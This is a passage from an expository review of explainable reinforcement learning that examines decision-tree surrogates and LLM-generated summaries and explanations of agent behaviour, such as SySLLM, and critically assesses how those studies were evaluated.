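Weighting states by how much reward a mistake would lose makes this problem worse in one respect. A small tree trained this way will leave out habits that barely affect the agent's reward, such as always passing on the left when either side would do. That is sensible if the tree is meant to replace the agent's policy, but someone who shares a road with the agent would want to know about the habit.

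A tree also shows what the agent does but not why. Like the StarCraft II tree, it may test different variables from the ones the network relies on. In Atari Pong, the DQN played from images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. If the network had depended on the displayed score, as the Amidar agent did, the tree could not have revealed this because the score was not one of its inputs.

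The failure in simplified Pong shows how much a tree and a network can differ even when both play perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues report that the original network did not have the fault they found in the tree, though they could not rule out other faults. A fault in a surrogate is therefore only a reason to suspect the network, but it identifies a state in which to test the network.

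## Summaries written by language models

The labels on a CAPS graph combine phrases that a person wrote in advance. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can instead write a whole description of an agent from a record of its play. *From Actions to Words*, which appeared at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, presents one such method, SySLLM. The LLM receives only a written record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and has no access to the agent's network.

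### From recorded games to a summary

In the main test environment, Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to pick up a key in a small grid and open a locked door. At every step, a rule-based program turns the agent's observation into a sentence, such as one saying that a locked door is ahead and a key is to the left. It also turns the action into a phrase such as "move forward", and stores both with the episode number and the reward so far. The record for each agent covers 50 episodes. The prompt combines this record with instructions, a description of the environment and a request for a concise summary that non-technical readers can follow.

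When a record is too long for the LLM to process at once, SySLLM splits it, has the LLM summarise each part, and then has it combine the summaries. The researchers needed this for Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The LLM summarised each of five episodes and then combined the results. When combining them, it cannot recover details that the episode summaries left out. The prompt for this step also asks the LLM to calculate how much the mix of actions varied between episodes, which is hard to do from prose. A program could count the actions exactly and give the LLM the totals.

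An LLM can write a different text each time, so the program requests ten candidates. A second model converts each text Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If c is the average of the ten lists, the distance of each candidate from the average is

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

The program keeps the candidate fifth closest to the average, because the researchers found that summaries near the average tend to be general and those further away more specific. This step compares the candidates only with one another, so if all ten contain the same false claim, the one it keeps will too.

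### What one summary gets wrong

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full summary of an Unlock agent with a wide field of view. According to the summary, the agent fetches the key and then opens the door, usually in 15 to 25 steps when it succeeds. It turns towards the nearest key or door, which suggests that it follows a simple rule of keeping the distance short. It gets around walls without becoming stuck, and some of the variation in its behaviour may be exploration. It reacts to objects as they come into view because it can perceive only what is close by.

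Much of this fits the agent, which averaged about 20 steps per episode over 500 test episodes. But the summary refers to 70 episodes, and the researchers had logged only 50. The 70 may come from the 70-step limit. The last point is also wrong. Admoni and colleagues describe the agent as able to see every square in front of it, so it may have to turn around to find a distant object but does not have to approach it. The summary even recommends a wider field of vision.

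The prompt may have caused this error, since it suggests that the agent may see only part of the grid and asks how this affects its decisions. Another Unlock agent really is short-sighted, with a view of 3 × 3 squares, and its summary makes almost the same claim. The claim therefore doesn't help readers tell the two agents apart, although their field of view is the main difference between them.

The prompt also states that the goal is to open the door, so the summary is not independent evidence that the agent pursues this goal. If the method were used on the corridor agent that always walks right, with a prompt that named the larger coin as the goal, the summary for the original corridor would probably describe the agent as heading for the larger coin, which is the mistake an explanation should expose.

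### Comparison with experts

The researchers used gpt-4-turbo to summarise nine agents. Seven agents played grid tasks, including Unlock, and two played Crafter. One agent in Unlock and one in Crafter chose actions at random.

Six graduate students experienced in training agents helped check the LLM's summaries of eight agents, with three students assigned to each agent. For each agent, the students watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries, following instructions similar to the LLM's prompt. The researchers then divided every summary into individual claims. Recall is the share of a student's claims that the LLM's summary also contains, with half a point for a partial match. If a student makes five claims and the LLM's summary matches three fully and one partly, recall is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Precision is the share of the LLM's claims that the student accepts, including claims the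 student had not thought of.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.889 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.911 |

These are averages of the individual experts' scores, and three differ slightly from the averages in the paper. Overall, recall and precision are both about 0.84, which is substantial agreement. Recall is below 0.8 for three agents and precision is below 0.8 for two, although *From Actions to Words* describes both as consistently above 0.8.

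The paper gives one example of an invented claim, that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". All three experts rejected it. The agent has no action for checking, so the record can't show it doing so. The paper should also have questioned the claim, in a table of examples, that the Lava Gap agent jumps the gap, but it treats the agent's 100% success rate as support. As far as the published list of actions shows, agents in these grids can turn, move forward and handle objects, but not jump. "Jumping" may be a loose paraphrase, but a success rate can't confirm that the agent jumps.

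Precision is also a weak test of claims about an agent's reasons, because the experts had only a video. They could judge whether a claim fitted the agent's behaviour but not whether it identified the cause. The summary with the highest precision was of the random Crafter agent, which picks among 17 actions with equal probability. The summary describes a poor survival strategy, a lack of understanding of what crafting requires and a failure to learn from past mistakes. None of its six main points given in the paper states that the agent acts at random.

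The reliability of the experts' labels is uncertain too. The experts gave identical scores 70% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.72. Correcting for chance should lower the figure, so the two numbers can't both be right unless the researchers gave credit for near-agreement in only one of them.

### What 192 readers preferred

The user study compared the LLM's summaries with videos made by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant first watched an Unlock agent play for two minutes. They then saw both kinds of summary of that agent, in varying order, and rated them on eight statements.

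The text received higher ratings on all eight, and the overall difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻³³). When asked which summary was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text.

This is strong evidence of preference, but the design of the comparison favoured the text. People who have just watched two minutes of play have less to gain from another video than from a written account. One of the eight statements was also about whether the summary gave insights that were not immediately apparent from the video. A summary that invented a motive could score well on this statement because nothing in the video shows that motive.

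In the objective task, participants matched a summary to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. Each participant did this three times, with either text or highlights. Both groups did better than the 33% expected from guessing, and none of the three differences between them was significant. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the direction of the estimated difference varied. The paper's claim that people did "equally well or better" with text is therefore too strong. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

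For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

### Motives that the record cannot settle

Some participants commented on what they valued in the summaries. One noticed that the agent sometimes turned for no visible reason and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall.

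That example comes from the summary of the short-sighted agent, which describes the agent as using a "right-wall method". The record may well show that the agent often turns right at walls, but this could have several causes. The network may respond to walls. It may favour right turns whenever no key or door is in view, which would often happen beside a wall with a 3 × 3 view. Or the keys may have been on the right more often during training. The code contains no right-wall rule, so the agent has one only if the network happens to have learned something equivalent.

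Researchers could separate some of these causes by changing the room. If the agent turns right because of the wall, it should stop doing so in an open space, and if it has learned where keys usually are, retraining it with keys on the left should change the habit. Déletang and colleagues used the same kinds of intervention to separate the effect of the floor from that of the pill. Admoni and colleagues had a simulator that could run such tests but report none, so they check the stated motives only against people's impressions of the behaviour.

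The Crafter prompt includes one safeguard, an instruction to describe what the agent does consistently instead of speculating about why. This did not fully work, as the summary of the trained agent still contains the claim that it "sacrifices exploration efficiency for achievement unlocking", which implies a deliberate trade-off.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach and notes that records of observed states and actions are enough to explain any type of policy. This makes the approach practical, but, as with the corridor agent, the records may fit more than one reason for the same behaviour.

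### Predicting an agent's actions

An LLM that understands an agent should be able to predict what the agent will do. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They used about 2,000 recorded steps from four classic control tasks and three robot arm tasks. After reading a short history of states, actions and rewards, the LLM had to predict the agent's next action from its current state, or the next state from the current state and action. It also had to infer an action from the states before and after it, or an earlier state from the action taken and the state that followed.

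In Mountain Car, where guessing among three actions would be right a third of the time, the LLMs did better than chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that general knowledge about cars and hills helped. The LLMs did worse in tasks with more complicated states and actions. A longer history usually improved predictions up to a point, after which it sometimes made them worse.

Accuracy also depended on the format of the answer. In Pendulum, GPT-3.5 was right up to 57% of the time when asked for the torque as a number, but only 39% when asked to choose the range containing that number. The smaller Llama model scored up to 48% and 11%, respectively. An LLM that could predict the agent's action should not lose so much accuracy when sorting the same value into a range, so part of the failure may be arithmetic.

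The researchers also asked each LLM to judge a possible next action in Mountain Car, which was only sometimes the agent's real choice. They scored the judgments in two ways and counted the errors in the LLMs' reasoning over 50 steps.

| Model | Agrees with the agent's real choice | Correct according to a human reviewer | Errors in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 60% | 29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52% | 40% | 104 |
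| Llama 3, 70 billion | 65% | 67% | 42 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of scoring rank the models consistently, but the top two models swap places. The scores differ because the agent sometimes acted illogically and the reviewer marked those actions wrong. Agreement with the agent's actual choice is the better standard for explaining an agent, since an explanation should also cover the illogical actions.

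*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu et al., 2025), the later journal version, reports a related weakness, that the LLMs' existing beliefs about optimal behaviour limited how well they understood what the agent actually did. An LLM could therefore supply a sensible motive for a mistake, as the action influence model does because its goals are drawn by hand.

### Explaining single decisions

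An LLM can also receive evidence from inside the agent. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs of different sizes to explain single actions in CartPole and Lunar Lander. Each prompt contained the state, the action, a description of the environment and a score for how much each state feature influenced the choice. The scores came from integrated gradients, a method that changes the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each feature along the way.

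They compared three ways of producing the explanation:

- With chain-of-thought prompting, the LLM reasons step by step and writes one explanation.
- With Monte Carlo tree search, it repeatedly criticises and revises its explanations. An LLM scores each version, the program decides which version to develop further, and the best one becomes the answer.
- With supervised fine-tuning, the researchers train the LLM further on examples of explanations, so that it can produce a better one in a single attempt.

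Human reviewers scored the explanations for soundness (logical consistency) and fidelity (agreement with the feature scores, not with the agent's behaviour). Chain-of-thought prompting often led to reasoning errors. Compared with it, tree search raised soundness by an average of 23% and fidelity by 17% for larger models, while fine-tuning raised them by 58% and 52% for smaller ones. These gains don't show what share of the explanations was correct.

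The fidelity score should penalize an LLM for inventing an explanation based on the cart's position when integrated gradients attribute a CartPole action mainly to the pole's angle. But the LLM had the attribution scores in its prompt, so it could do well by restating them. The attribution scores may also mislead, as Atrey and colleagues found with saliency maps. Even if the angle did matter, the scores do not show why, so "It pushed left to stop the pole falling" adds a purpose that they do not contain. Researchers could test this explanation by changing only the angle and checking whether the agent's push changes as the explanation implies, but neither soundness nor fidelity requires such a test.

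An LLM judge agreed closely with the human reviewers (rank correlation 0.88). This makes it practical to score many explanations, but the judge could share the reviewers' mistakes about the agent. The tree search also rewarded fluent language, which makes explanations easier to read but not more accurate.

### Making the text testable

The LLMs in the main studies are old. Even the 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* uses gpt-4-turbo, and newer models would probably miscount less and handle long records better. The low prediction scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 should therefore not be treated as limits of current LLMs. Even a stronger model can't determine the cause when the record fits several, although it could list the competing explanations and propose experiments to distinguish them.

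*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) tests the text more directly by converting written explanations into transparent rules, whose performance a program can measure. The rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks. The conversion is also a useful filter, because a vague sentence about good spatial awareness would be hard to turn into a rule. But rules can earn a high reward without matching the agent, as the policies in Bastani and colleagues' corridor showed, so the rules' actions also need to be compared with the agent's.

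In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) trained LLMs with a reward model designed to capture how people judge explanations. In evaluations by humans and LLMs, the resulting explanations allowed more accurate predictions of the agent's real decisions than explanations from LLMs trained with several existing methods. Prediction is a better test of an explanation than whether people prefer it, because a pleasant but false explanation should eventually lead to wrong predictions.

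An LLM may also have read many accounts of how to solve a familiar test environment such as Mountain Car, and could produce a coherent, stable explanation from memory without using the agent's record. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, by Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, compared the coherence, helpfulness and stability of several LLMs' explanations of agents' failures. Researchers could check whether an LLM is relying on memory by giving it the record of an agent deliberately trained to have a bad habit. An explanation that describes the textbook strategy instead of the habit is not about that agent.
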